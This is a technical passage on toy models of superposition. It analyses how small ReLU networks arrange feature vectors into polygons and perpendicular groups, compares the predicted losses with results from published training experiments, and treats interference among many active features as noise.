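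### Perpendicular blocks

Elhage and colleagues noticed that their trained networks often split the features into small groups, such as triangles and antipodal pairs, that lie in mutually perpendicular subspaces. A shape built this way is called a tegum product. Features in different groups do not interfere, which the paper suggests may be why these arrangements arise, since many simultaneous interferences "could be really bad for" the model. The paper also notes that sparse patterns of interference make the one-active loss more important relative to the rest.

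This is exact in the expansion because D_A is zero unless all the features in A belong to one block, as with the 200 antipodal pairs. The total loss is then the sum of the blocks' individual losses, and the highest power of p equals the size of the largest block. For a network made of pentagons, N is 4 however many features it stores.

Small blocks have limited capacity. Antipodal pairs store two features per dimension, and pentagons store two and a half. A network that has to store many more features per dimension needs larger blocks, in which more features interfere with each output.

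The argument also explains why small blocks are favored, which the one-active loss cannot do. When there are between m + 1 and 2m features, all arrangements made of perpendicular simplices have zero first-order loss. Each simplex adds at least p²/3, and only antipodal pairs add exactly that, so for uniform values the best of these arrangements uses antipodal pairs and gives each remaining feature its own axis.

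### Third order and beyond

The coefficient of p³ for features i, j and k is

D_ijk = ℓ_ijk − ℓ_ij − ℓ_ik − ℓ_jk + ℓ_i + ℓ_j + ℓ_k

The three-feature term again splits by output. An output for a feature outside the three can receive interference from all three. An output for one of the three receives interference from the other two. Its contribution is the difference between how those two disturbances combine when its own feature is active and how they combine when it is inactive.

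With unit vectors, zero biases and only positive overlaps, the third-order terms vanish. The ReLU then never cuts anything off, so the error at each output is the square of a weighted sum of feature values, which contains products of at most two values. Third-order terms come from the cut-off, which happens when there are negative overlaps or a negative bias.

In the triangle, the simplest example, when all three features are active, output i falls short by x_i or by half the sum of the other two values, whichever is smaller. The average squared shortfall is 1/6 per output, so ℓ_123 = ½. Each pair has loss 1/8 and each feature alone has loss zero, so D_123 = ½ − 3/8 = 1/8. With unit vectors and zero biases, the triangle's loss is exactly 3p²/8 + p³/8 for every p.

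For an inactive output with r active neighbours, the formula with fourth powers generalises. If the overlaps are g_1, …, g_r, none of them zero, then

⟨max(Σ_i g_i x_i + b, 0)²⟩ = 2/((r + 2)!·g_1⋯g_r) · Σ_B (−1)^(r−|B|) (b + Σ_{i∈B} g_i)₊^(r+2)

where B runs over all subsets of the r neighbours. With r = 1 this is the pair energy. The formula is exact but quickly becomes impractical, because the number of sets of r neighbours grows roughly as N^r/r! and each needs 2^r terms. Once several interfering features are active on a typical input, many orders matter together and none of them dominates. It is then easier to treat the combined disturbance as random noise, as Guo and colleagues do with a Gaussian distribution.

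No general account of these higher terms seems to have been published. Gerraty's calculation is complete, but it covers only two features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) expands a related loss in the same limit for networks trained to recover features from a hidden layer. It explicitly considers only inputs with at most one active feature, and concludes that the loss is zero when no two features overlap positively. It leaves inputs with two or more active features in a remainder that shrinks faster than p. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner likewise write out the coefficient of p and leave the rest as "terms of order p²".

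When feature values are symmetric around zero, only their even powers survive the averaging. With a cubic activation, two active features with overlaps g and h therefore add 15(g⁴h² + g²h⁴)⟨x²⟩⟨x⁴⟩ to the loss at an inactive output, beyond what each adds alone. This extra term is never negative, whatever the signs of the overlaps, so on average the two disturbances can compound but never cancel.

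## Do trained networks settle into the predicted shapes?

If every input has exactly one active feature, there are no higher-order terms and the first-order energy is the whole loss, so any gap between the predicted and trained arrangements must come from training. Zhongtian Chen, Edmund Lau and colleagues tested this case in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, with six features in two hidden dimensions and the closed-form loss described earlier. Elhage and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 400 features in 30 dimensions, on data in which several features could be active at once.

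### Polygons as resting points

Gradient descent can come to rest only at a stationary point, where the loss has no slope in any direction. Chen and colleagues showed that regular polygons with four to eight corners are stationary points for the right vector length and bias, even when the network drops some other features. By symmetry, the loss at a regular polygon is equally sensitive to every angle between neighbours. Because these angles must add up to 360°, widening one and narrowing another by the same amount doesn't change the loss to first order. That leaves two polynomial equations for the common length and bias, which Chen and colleagues solved numerically. Polygons with five to eight corners are also local minima, so no small change lowers the loss.

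They found no solution for polygons with 9 to 203 corners when the number of corners is not a multiple of four, and they conjecture that none exists. For multiples of four, they conjecture that a solution always exists, and they found two for twelve corners. The first conjecture fails because a regular nonagon with squared length 2.62 and bias −1.54 is also a stationary point. Their search left out polygons like this one, as noted earlier.

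For six features, the solutions that matter most are these:

| Solution | Features stored | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, one dropped feature with a positive bias | 4 | 0.1042 | about 5 (estimated) |
| Pentagon, dropped feature with a negative bias | 5 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| Pentagon, dropped feature with a positive bias | 5 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

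The hexagon has the lowest loss, so a perfect optimiser would always find it.

### When the hexagon overtakes the pentagon

The last column of the table matters when data are limited. Chen and colleagues treated the network as a statistical model and asked how probable each setting of its weights and biases is, given N training samples. Their prior on every parameter is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, which makes small values more probable. Each sample then lowers the probability of settings that reconstruct it badly, and the result is the posterior distribution. A solution can hold a large share of the posterior because its loss is low or because a large volume of nearby settings is almost as good.

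The local learning coefficient, λ, measures that volume. The volume of settings whose loss lies within ε of the solution's loss shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a smaller λ means a larger volume. In simple cases λ is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises. The network has 18 parameters, twelve weights and six biases. Rotation is the only way to change a hexagon without raising the loss, which leaves 17 directions and λ = 8.5. In a pentagon whose sixth output is always zero, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias can also change slightly without raising the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7. If the sixth bias is positive, these three parameters are no longer free, because the bias must equal 1/12 and the sixth vector must be zero.

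The solution with the smallest value of

N·L + λ ln N + c

holds most of the posterior, where L is its loss and c is a constant that Chen and colleagues attribute mainly to the prior. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon saves 0.0206 per sample. It adds 1.5 ln N for the larger coefficient, and 2.75 because the prior makes the hexagon's longer vectors and larger biases less probable. The two sides balance at N = 601.

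They checked this with Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, a random walk that visits parameter settings in proportion to their probability. For each dataset size N, they used ten datasets and sorted the visited settings by the number of corners in the vectors' outline and the number of positive biases. The outline changed from a pentagon to a hexagon between N = 600 and N = 700.

The switch itself is better evidence than the close numerical match. Without the prior's contribution, the formula puts the balance near 445 samples, and Chen and colleagues say such constants are not well understood. Their stated likelihood, proportional to exp(−½‖x − x′‖²), weights each sample's squared error by ½, while the calculation uses the full squared error. With the ½ included, the same equation gives about 1,300 samples. The agreement at 600 is therefore exact only if the sampler also omitted the ½.

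Smaller cases support the general picture. With four features, the square has zero loss and dominates at every N. With five, the pentagon replaces the square as N grows. A square with a positive bias on the fifth output has a lower loss than the plain square, 0.0567 against 0.0667, but it never dominates, as the formula predicts. The method works only over a range of sample sizes. Below about 400 samples, many of the settings the random walks visit resemble none of the known solutions, and at 4,000 the walks mostly stay near where they began.

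### Plateaus in training

Chen and colleagues then trained networks with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small batch of samples. They started one set of runs from a slightly disturbed square and a second set, of 400 runs, from parameter settings drawn from the posterior at N = 100. Each run used 1,000 training samples.

The loss typically stayed level for a long time, dropped suddenly and levelled off again. The plateaus matched the losses calculated for the polygons and their variants. One run began with three stored features at a loss of about 0.153, moved to a square with one positive bias at 0.104 and then to the pentagon at 0.069. The estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop, so training moved from more degenerate solutions with high loss to less degenerate ones with low loss.

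In every observed step but one, the network starts to store a feature that had a positive bias. The exception is a step from the pentagon to the same pentagon with a positive sixth bias. Features whose output is zero for every input, often called dead, stay dead. Listed runs with three dead features got as far as three stored features, at a loss of 0.167, while runs with two got as far as the square and runs with one reached the pentagon. This fits Guo and colleagues' point that gradient descent cannot move the bias of an output that is always zero.

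No run went from the pentagon to the hexagon. The local shape of the loss explains why this step is hard. If the sixth output is dead and its bias is at least as negative as the others, the sixth vector can point in any direction, with a length of up to 0.24, without changing the loss, so there is no gradient to lengthen it. If the sixth bias is positive, the output is always on, and both positive and negative interference add to the loss, as in a linear model. A short sixth vector then adds more loss through interference than it removes by representing the sixth feature, and the loss rises in every direction except rotation. Chen and colleagues allow that the step may happen with a low probability per update. Neubauer and Assis had the same difficulty with different data, seldom reaching a hexagon from a random start.

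The energy therefore predicts the heights of the plateaus accurately, but not which one a run ends on. That depends on which features start out dead and on the noise in the updates. Because Chen and colleagues chose the disturbed square as a starting point to make runs pass through high-loss solutions early, the number of plateaus in these runs is a poor guide to training from scratch.

They also propose that for every jump between two solutions in training, the posterior moves between the same two solutions as the sample size N grows. The reverse does not hold, because the posterior moves from pentagon to hexagon and training does not. Their analysis was inconclusive for two of the observed jumps, because the posterior would move at sample sizes too small for the formula.

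Plateaus alone are weak evidence for a pair energy. Deep linear networks, which have no ReLU, also pass a series of stationary points with successively lower loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes similar pauses and rapid transitions in a network learning to find a shortest path on a grid. In small language models, the learning coefficient also usually rises during a stage of training, though not always, according to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). The better evidence in the toy model is that the pair energy gives the loss of each plateau with no adjustable parameter.

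### Four hundred features in thirty dimensions

Elhage and colleagues gave all 400 features the same importance and sparsity, and trained networks at many sparsity levels. They first plotted the number of hidden dimensions per stored feature, which they estimated as m divided by the sum of the squared vector lengths. As features became rarer, the curve fell, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. The estimate is accurate only if stored vectors have length 1. For the best pentagon at first order, with squared lengths of 1.37, it gives 0.29 dimensions per feature instead of 0.40.

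Their second measure is the feature dimensionality D_i, the share of a dimension that feature i occupies. Rescaling all the vectors together leaves D_i unchanged, so it does not have this problem. For a group of equivalent features spread evenly over its own subspace, D_i is the number of dimensions in that subspace divided by the number of features.

The features clustered at a few fractions when plotted individually, except for those the network had dropped, which were at zero. The last column gives the first-order loss that each shape removes per hidden dimension with optimal lengths and biases, in units of the loss from dropping one feature.

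| D_i | Shape | Thomson solution? | Loss removed per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron, 4 features in 3 dimensions | Yes, for 4 charges | 1.3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle, 3 in 2 | Yes, for 3 charges | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | Antipodal pair, 2 in 1 | Yes, for 2 charges | 2.0 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon, 5 in 2 | Only as part of the solution for 7 charges | 2.4 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism, 8 in 3 | Yes, for 8 charges | 2.6 |

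The pentagon is the exception, because five charges on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid. A pentagon has the lowest energy only if the charges must stay on a circle. It also appears as the ring around the middle of the pentagonal bipyramid, the solution for seven charges.

The comparison with Thomson's problem also needs a reason for two- and three-dimensional shapes to appear in a layer with 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point to the perpendicular groups described earlier. Such groups would also explain why doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of stored features, and why the number of available features hardly mattered once it was much larger than m.

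*Toy Models of Superposition* offers a pattern of split lines as further evidence. A triangular bipyramid has five features in three dimensions, an average of 3/5 of a dimension per feature, but the plot has no line at 3/5. Instead, features appear together at 2/3 and 1/2. A bipyramid should produce these two lines because it consists of a triangle, whose features get 2/3 each, and an antipodal pair at right angles to it, whose features get 1/2 each. But any network that contains a triangle and an antipodal pair in perpendicular subspaces should produce the same lines, whether or not the two are connected. The split lines are therefore evidence for perpendicular groups, but not specifically for the five-charge solution.

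### Where the clusters disagree with the first-order energy

The first-order energy explains the line at 1/2. With 30 dimensions, the 2m bound allows up to 60 features without interference, and only antipodal pairs reach that bound. The first-order energy explains the other lines less well. With 400 features and only 30 dimensions, triangles and tetrahedra never have the lowest first-order energy, because antipodal pairs remove more loss per dimension.

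The first-order loss does not favour pentagons or antiprisms either, because a much denser packing is available. In 23 dimensions there are 276 lines through the origin, every pair of which meets at an angle with cosine 1/5. Each line contains two unit vectors, which gives 552 vectors, and no two of them have an inner product above 0.2. Suppose a network represents its features with any 400 of these vectors, scaled to squared length 1.375, and has every bias set to −0.275. When a single feature is active, the bias cancels its interference with the other outputs, and the error in the feature's own output is only 3.2% of the loss from dropping it. This network stores all 400 features and removes 97% of the first-order loss, while antipodal pairs store 60 and remove 15%.

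This packing does badly when two features are active together, because their combined interference easily exceeds the bias. By a second-order estimate, antipodal pairs have lower loss once p rises above about 0.002, where an average input still has fewer than one active feature. The clusters that Elhage and colleagues found are therefore not the best arrangements for extremely rare features. They arise either when features are more common, because small perpendicular groups limit the error when features are active together, or in training runs that stopped at a higher loss than necessary.

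In a later comment on the paper, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, two of its authors, write that structures often became cleaner when more features competed for space, especially at high sparsity, and when training lasted longer. The sharpness of the clusters therefore depends partly on training time. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced similar dimensionality plots, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the results.

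The large networks also changed in jumps. Elhage and colleagues followed every feature's dimensionality in a network that ended with only antipodal pairs. Some features switched abruptly between values and swapped places, and the loss dropped at the same time. The researchers suspect that a smooth loss curve in a larger network is the sum of many such jumps. Tom McGrath of DeepMind calculated the exact loss for two features in one dimension without biases. He found two separate minima for some settings and suggested that jumps between minima might cause the abrupt changes. The plateaus in the six-feature runs fit this idea, but nobody matched the plateaus of the 400-feature networks to calculated losses, so the shapes are the only evidence for the energy in that experiment.

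### How much a matching shape proves

Antipodal points, equilateral triangles and regular tetrahedra are universally optimal in the sense of Cohn and Kumar, which means they minimize energy under a broad class of repulsive forces. Finding them in a trained network is therefore weak evidence about which force acts between its features.

The square antiprism is more informative because it is not universally optimal, so its proportions can depend on the force. Each corner has two neighbours in its own square and two in the other square. In Thomson's solution for electric charges, the cosines of the angles to these neighbours are 0.31 and 0.17 respectively, so the pair in the other square is slightly farther away. For feature vectors of equal length with zero bias, the first-order energy gives almost the same values, 0.31 and 0.18. A negative bias brings the two values closer together, until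 both reach 0.26 and interference from single active features disappears. Measuring these angles in trained networks would test the force, and in particular whether the bias sets its range. Measuring the dimensionality alone would not, since a cube also gives 3/8.

The clusters can also be explained without any force. Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the dimensionalities add up to the number of hidden dimensions, the features split into evenly spread groups, and the fractions follow. They note that this condition fixes the exact shape only for simplices, such as the triangle and the tetrahedron, and that determining other shapes also requires the pattern of overlaps within the group. So the fractions are evidence that the network uses its space efficiently, whether or not a pair energy is the cause.

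Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to carry over to real networks but called the geometry and the learning dynamics "much more uncertain". One reason for caution is that Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research, who replicated the uniform-feature plot, found that the diagrams showing when superposition occurs look quite different with other activation functions. Another is that the sharp fractions come from features that are independent, equally important and equally rare. Researchers have found polytopes formed by categorical features in language models, but *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes these from the regular polytopes of the toy model.

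## What happens when features become common, unequal or correlated

Researchers have also trained small networks on features that are common, unequally frequent or correlated.

### From one active feature to several

Neubauer and Assis trained the six-feature network of *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* on features that are either 0 or 1. They trained 400 networks at each of ten sparsity settings, with the features more common at each successive setting. Half of the networks started from the hexagon with squared length 2 and bias −1, which has zero loss when one feature is active. The other half started from a square with random noise added. Each network was trained for 20,000 passes over 1,024 inputs.

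| Sparsity S | p = 1 − S | Solutions with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.964 to 1 | 0 to 0.036 | Hexagons |
| 0.938 | 0.062 | A pentagon with one axis of symmetry |
| 0.892 | 0.108 | Pentagons and squares, with similar losses |
| 0.811 | 0.189 | Various four-sided shapes |
| 0.671 | 0.329 | Triangles and four-sided shapes |
| 0.426 | 0.574 | Five-sided shapes with only positive biases |

At S = 0.993, the best run from a noisy square became a pentagon with one dead feature, and the worst stayed a square. Neubauer and Assis attribute most of the extra loss in these runs to dead features. A few further tests suggested that a step size ten times larger would have produced hexagons more often. Each training step used all 1,024 inputs, so there was no sampling noise to push a run out of a poor solution. Runs that started from a hexagon did better, ending close to the lowest loss found even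 when features were common.

### Where the pentagon overtakes the hexagon

For independent binary features, the expansion in powers of p gives a quick estimate of where the hexagon stops being the best shape. The hexagon and the matching pentagon, with squared length 1.45 and bias −0.45, both reconstruct a single active feature perfectly. Their stored features cause errors only when at least two are active:

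- In the hexagon, two active neighbours give a loss of 2, two features with one between them give 3, and two opposite features give 2. There are six, six and three such pairs, so the loss is about 36p².
- In the pentagon, two active neighbours give 0.4 and two non-neighbours give 2.2. There are five pairs of each type, which add 13p², and the dropped sixth feature adds p.

The two losses are equal at p = 1/23, or about 0.043. This lies between the last hexagon in the sweep, at p = 0.036, and the pentagon at p = 0.062.

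The agreement is a coincidence, because the features in the sweep were not independent. Neubauer and Assis first drew them independently, then switched to a rule that gives every input at least one active feature. The simplest rule of this kind turns on one feature at random and then each of the others with probability p. The probability that a given pair is active on its own is then close to p/3 instead of p². The hexagon's loss becomes about 12p. The pentagon's becomes about 13p/3, plus the share of inputs that contain the sixth feature, (1 + 5p)/6. The two losses are equal at p = 1/41, or about 0.024, so the pentagon should already have the lower loss at p = 0.036.

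Both estimates keep the lengths and biases at values that are perfect for one active feature. If the active output falls slightly below 1 and the neighbours' outputs rise slightly above 0, the loss on inputs with one active feature grows only as the square of these changes, while the loss on inputs with two active features falls in proportion to them. This adjustment reduces the loss much more for the hexagon than for the pentagon. At p = 0.036, the hexagon's best squared length is 1.36, with a bias of −0.57, and its loss falls from 0.406 to 0.306. The pentagon's loss falls only from 0.312 to 0.305 if the sixth feature's bias equals that feature's mean.

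The table gives the loss, summed over the six outputs, for regular polygons with the best common length and bias. Dropped features have a bias equal to their mean.

| p | Hexagon | Pentagon, one dropped | Square, two dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | **0.194** | 0.233 | 0.327 |
| 0.036 | 0.306 | **0.305** | 0.367 |
| 0.062 | 0.448 | **0.417** | 0.434 |
| 0.108 | 0.635 | 0.602 | **0.557** |

The hexagon and the pentagon now tie at about p = 0.035, which is almost exactly the sweep's S = 0.964 setting. A random sample of 1,024 inputs could easily decide which is ahead there. At p = 0.062 the pentagon is clearly better, as Neubauer and Assis found. At p = 0.108 the square is about 8% better than the regular pentagon, but the two were close in the sweep. Irregular pentagons, like the one that came out best at p = 0.062, may account for the difference.

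For independent features, the same adjustment moves the crossing from 0.043 to about 0.10, and the hexagon would still be the best regular polygon at S = 0.938. The sweep therefore fits the rule with one feature always on much better than the rule for independent features.

A dead feature raises the loss noticeably near the crossing. At p = 0.036, a pentagon whose sixth output is always zero has a loss of 0.344, 12% above the hexagon's. With a positive sixth bias, the pentagon would match the hexagon's loss.

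At S = 0.426, an average of 3.9 of the six features are on, and all the biases in the best solutions are positive, so the ReLU cuts off very little and the network is close to a linear model. The best linear model for data with one feature always on has an average squared error of 0.151 per output, and Neubauer and Assis report an error a little above 0.15. In the linear model, many arrangements of six features in two dimensions have equal or nearly equal error, which may explain why different shapes reached similar losses at this sparsity. One solution had six vectors in a hexagon, and another gave a whole dimension to one feature and put the other five in the second.

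### One feature rarer than the rest

Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of unequal frequencies using five equally important features in two dimensions. They fixed the activation probability of four features at 0.05 and varied that of the fifth. When the fifth feature was more common than the others, the other four vectors moved away from it. When it was rarer, they moved towards it. When it was about 2.5 times rarer, the best solution changed abruptly to one in which the fifth feature's vector was zero and the other four formed two antipodal pairs.

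The weighted pair energy explains the gradual part of this. Suppose four features have activation probability p and the fifth has ρp. If the biases are equal, the fifth feature's pair energy with a neighbour is (1 + ρ)p·E, compared with 2p·E for two neighbours among the other four. With unit vectors and zero biases, the forces balance when the fifth feature's neighbours are about 67° away from it for ρ = 0.4 and about 77° away for ρ = 2, compared with 72° in the regular pentagon.

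The energy also gives a rough threshold for the collapse. At first order, each active feature in the best pentagon causes a loss of 0.0158, so the pentagon's loss is 0.0158(4 + ρ)p. Two antipodal pairs have a loss of ρp/3 from the dropped feature. The two losses are equal at ρ = 0.20, where the fifth feature is five times rarer than the others. This is twice the ratio at which the collapse was observed.

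However, p = 0.05 is large enough for the second-order terms to matter. They add 2.14p²(0.6 + 0.4ρ) to the pentagon's loss and 2p²/3 to the loss of the antipodal pairs. The 0.4ρ term appears because the fifth feature belongs to four of the ten pairs. The second-order terms move the crossing to ρ = 0.34, where the fifth feature is 2.9 times rarer than the others. This is close to the observed value of about 2.5, although the estimate keeps the pentagon regular and leaves out third-order terms.

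Elhage and colleagues also plotted runs that ended in the worse of the two arrangements. This let them follow each arrangement's loss past the crossing and confirm that the curves have different slopes where they cross. The best loss is therefore continuous, but its slope jumps. The best arrangement changes suddenly even though the frequencies change smoothly, and gradient descent often stays in the old arrangement after it stops being the best.

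In *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, Jain (2024) trained five-feature networks with a different sparsity for each feature. The networks never stored more than four features. With equal importances, the dropped features were often the most frequent ones. Under the first-order loss, the rarest features should be dropped instead, because dropping feature k adds p_k/3 to the loss.

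The prediction can fail when a feature is active on nearly every input. The bias can supply such a feature's average value, so the model only has to store the variation around it. If the feature is always active with uniform values, its variance is 0.083, and storing it lowers the loss by that amount. Storing a pair of opposite features in the same dimension, each active on a fifth of inputs, lowers the loss by 0.100. Dropping the common feature can therefore give the lower loss. But unlike Elhage and colleagues, Jain did not select the runs with the lowest loss, so poor training could also explain why the feature was dropped.

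Results from much larger networks agree with the first-order prediction. Guo and colleagues gave thousands of features power-law frequencies, so that feature i is active with probability proportional to i^(−ε). Networks too narrow to store every feature mostly stored the frequent ones. As the hidden layer widened, networks stored more features, roughly in order of frequency.

### Why correlation breaks the expansion

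The expansion needs independence to turn a count of active features into a power of p. If feature j is active on a fraction ρ of the inputs that contain feature i, the two are active together with probability ρp. With no positive biases, the loss up to two active features is

L ≈ p Σ_i ℓ_i + Σ_{i<j} P(i and j both active) · D_ij

where D_ij is the extra loss when both are active. Independent features have ρ = p, so the second sum is of order p² and becomes negligible as features become rarer. If ρ stays fixed, both sums are of order p. Making features rarer then shrinks them at the same rate, and the one-active loss never takes over. When r features always appear together, terms with up to r active features are all of order p.

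For two independent features in one dimension without biases, Gerraty calculated that opposite vectors give a lower loss than identical vectors when p is below 0.582. Inputs with neither feature add nothing to the loss, so the loss divided by p depends only on ρ, the probability that one feature is present when the other is. With correlated features, the threshold applies to ρ instead of p. Two features that each appear once in a million inputs have a lower loss with identical vectors if each accompanies the other more than 58% of the time.

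Consider two features that always appear together, with independent values uniform between 0 and 1. With no biases, the loss is p times the following:

| Arrangement | Loss divided by p |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular unit vectors, using two dimensions | 0 |
| Identical vectors of squared length 0.5 | 0.083 |
| Opposite vectors of squared length 1.5 | 0.292 |
| One unit vector, the other feature dropped | 0.333 |

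Opposite vectors, which are the best use of a single dimension for rare independent features, are only slightly better here than dropping a feature, because the two signals cancel in the hidden layer when both features are active. Identical vectors store the sum of the two values, and each output returns half of that sum. Because the two values are usually not far apart, this removes seven eighths of the loss that comes from storing neither feature.

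The expansion can be partly recovered when features fall into independent groups and are correlated only within them. The derivation is unchanged, with groups in place of features. The first-order term is then the loss with one group active, including all the interference inside that group. This term is no longer a sum over pairs of features, because several members of the group can disturb the same output outside the group at once, and their effects add or cancel before the ReLU.

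### Correlated and anticorrelated sets

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on data with correlated or anticorrelated sets of features. In a correlated set, a single random draw makes either all the features active or none of them, and the active features take independent values. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

With two correlated pairs in two hidden dimensions, the trained networks arranged the four features in a square, with the members of each pair at right angles. For independent features, every assignment of features to corners has the same loss. With correlated pairs, the assignment changes the loss at order p. The learned square has zero loss whenever only one pair is active, while a square with the members of each pair at opposite corners would have a loss of about 0.3p per pair.

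When the data contained two anticorrelated pairs of features, the networks placed the two features in each pair opposite each other. Those two features are never active together, so with unit vectors, zero biases and perpendicular pairs, the loss is exactly zero however common the features are. Anticorrelation is the only departure from independence that makes the one-active energy more accurate, at least inside a set.

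Three correlated pairs in two dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. When features were rare, the networks formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As features became more common, the members of a pair merged into a single direction, one pair after another:

| Activation probability | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
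| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Close to principal component analysis |

The loss from one active pair explains the rare end of this sequence. Three merged pairs at 120° to each other have a loss of p/12 per pair. A hexagon with zero biases and squared length 2/3 has a lower loss, p/18 per pair, because each output gets more of its own feature's value than of its partner's. The remaining steps depend on inputs with several active pairs, and nobody seems to have calculated where each merger should happen. Elhage and colleagues attributed the merging in one of their hexagon experiments to a failure of training, so runs that stopped too early may also have affected the boundaries in the table.

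In a larger network with ten hidden dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features, each set formed a nearly perpendicular basis. If each vector of the second set points exactly opposite a vector of the first, the ReLU removes all the interference when only one set is active, leaving no error. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may also have little superposition among features that tend to appear together. Standard tools such as principal component analysis would then work on a suitable subset of inputs, even if the whole network stores far more features than dimensions.

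When the networks had to represent two correlated sets of three features in three dimensions, they first learned something close to a principal component solution, which mixes the features within a set. They later separated the features and usually ended with an octahedron in which each feature points opposite one from the other set.

### Words that help to reconstruct each other

Interference can help when features are strongly correlated, whereas in all the arrangements so far it was harmful or neutral. If two binary features always appear together and share a direction with squared length ½, each output receives half of its signal from its own feature and half from its partner. Both outputs are then exactly 1 when the features are present, and the loss is zero. The pair energy would count their overlap as a loss, because it is based on the assumption that each feature usually appears alone.

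*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives the general form for a linear model. If the correlations confine the data to a subspace of at most m dimensions, the best model projects onto that subspace. The total interference at output i is then

Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i

which is exactly the part of x_i that feature i's own shortened vector fails to supply. The paper calls this constructive interference. It also uses less weight. The squared entries of W add up to m for such a projection, compared with about one per stored feature if the ReLU has to filter the interference. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the constructive arrangement.

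A test with twelve features shows both mechanisms. The features were correlated in a cycle, so each appeared most often with its neighbours. A linear network placed them in a circle that matched the cycle. A ReLU network did the same with fewer than six hidden dimensions, but formed antipodal pairs with six to ten. With twelve dimensions, the vectors were perpendicular. Antipodal pairs need at least six dimensions to hold all twelve features, so the arrangement changes at the 2m bound here, even though the features are correlated.

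The researchers then trained the same type of network on words. Each input recorded, as zeros and ones, which of 10,000 common words appeared in a 20-line block of Wikipedia text. In a network with 200 hidden dimensions, the vectors of related words, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when the researchers added weight decay. If all pairs of features repelled each other, the vectors would spread out instead.

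The twelve months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions, as they did in a principal component analysis of the data. January appears more often with February and December than with August, and its vector lay closer to theirs. A linear readout explained 98% of the variance in the month features, so these features hardly needed the ReLU. The vector for "Christmas" pointed towards the months it appears with, so "December" raised the output for "Christmas" when both words were in the text. When all twelve months were present, their contributions nearly cancelled.

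Words related to the Beatles are the clearest example of what the one-active loss misses. When "Beatles" or a band member's surname was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed almost none of it, so these features would look almost dropped by the one-active loss alone. In real text, however, the network explained more than half of the variance of these words. For 81% of the validation texts that contained "Beatles", the reconstruction was better in context than in isolation.

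The ReLU and a negative bias still kept the output for "Beatles" at zero in texts that contained related words but not "Beatles" itself. In a network with 800 dimensions, the researchers classified 522 of the most frequent words as recoverable by a linear readout and 4,073 others as recoverable only with the ReLU. As they increased the number of hidden dimensions, the vectors for the months became nearly perpendicular, while those for the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve.

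A circle of features can form without constructive interference. The paper also found circles in networks trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number, on data where no two inputs were correlated. These networks store the sine and cosine of an angle as two ordinary features, so plotting the numbers along those two directions gives a circle even without superposition. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether neighbours on the circle appear together in the data.

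The paper does not derive a rule for when a network will use correlations and when it will filter interference. Such a rule cannot be derived from the first-order energy, which depends only on each feature's own frequency and values. Two datasets with the same frequencies have the same one-active energy formula, even if features are independent in one and always appear in pairs in the other.

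## Large networks, where many features are active at once

Small perpendicular groups such as pentagons cannot store dozens of features per dimension. In a network that does, each output overlaps slightly with thousands of features. If the average number of active features, Ē = np, is well above 1, every output receives many small disturbances on every input, and the expansion in powers of p is no longer practical. However, very crowded networks are easier to describe than moderately crowded ones, because a sum of many small independent terms is close to a normal distribution whatever the individual terms look like.

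### Interference as noise

The disturbance at output i is the sum of g_ij x_j over all other features j. Its average is a constant, which the bias can cancel. For values uniform between 0 and 1, its variance is

τ² = (p/3 − p²/4) Σ_{j≠i} g_ij²

If the disturbance is normally distributed, this variance is all that matters about the overlaps. Their signs and individual sizes drop out.

In *The Persian Rug*, Aditya Cowsik, Kfir Dolev and Alex Infanger tested the assumption on networks with up to 8,192 features and separate encoding and decoding matrices. For each output, they divided the sum of the cubed overlap sizes by the 3/2 power of the sum of their squares. A ratio near zero means that no small group of overlaps dominates. The largest ratio in each network fell towards zero as n grew, at every sparsity and width they tried. However, the ratio does not account for how many of the overlapping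 features are active. Including the feature values multiplies it by about 1.3/√p. For overlaps of equal size, the result is about 1.3/√(np), which is 0.18 when 50 features are active on average and 0.65 when four are. The normal approximation therefore needs a large Ē as well as a large n.

For random feature vectors, the interference can be exactly normal. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers vectors with normally distributed entries and inputs with exactly k active features, all of value 1. Given the length of the hidden vector, the signals at the inactive outputs are independent normal variables with a variance of about k/m. This holds even for small k because the randomness comes from the choice of vectors.

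When the noise is normally distributed, three numbers describe an output: its squared length, its bias and τ. In the networks in *The Persian Rug*, all three were nearly the same for every feature. In one with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries of the combined weight matrix were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases were −0.18 ± 0.01, while the off-diagonal entries looked like noise around zero. The differences between features shrank further as n grew. Training can set the length and the bias freely, but it cannot make τ arbitrarily small.

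### The Welch bound

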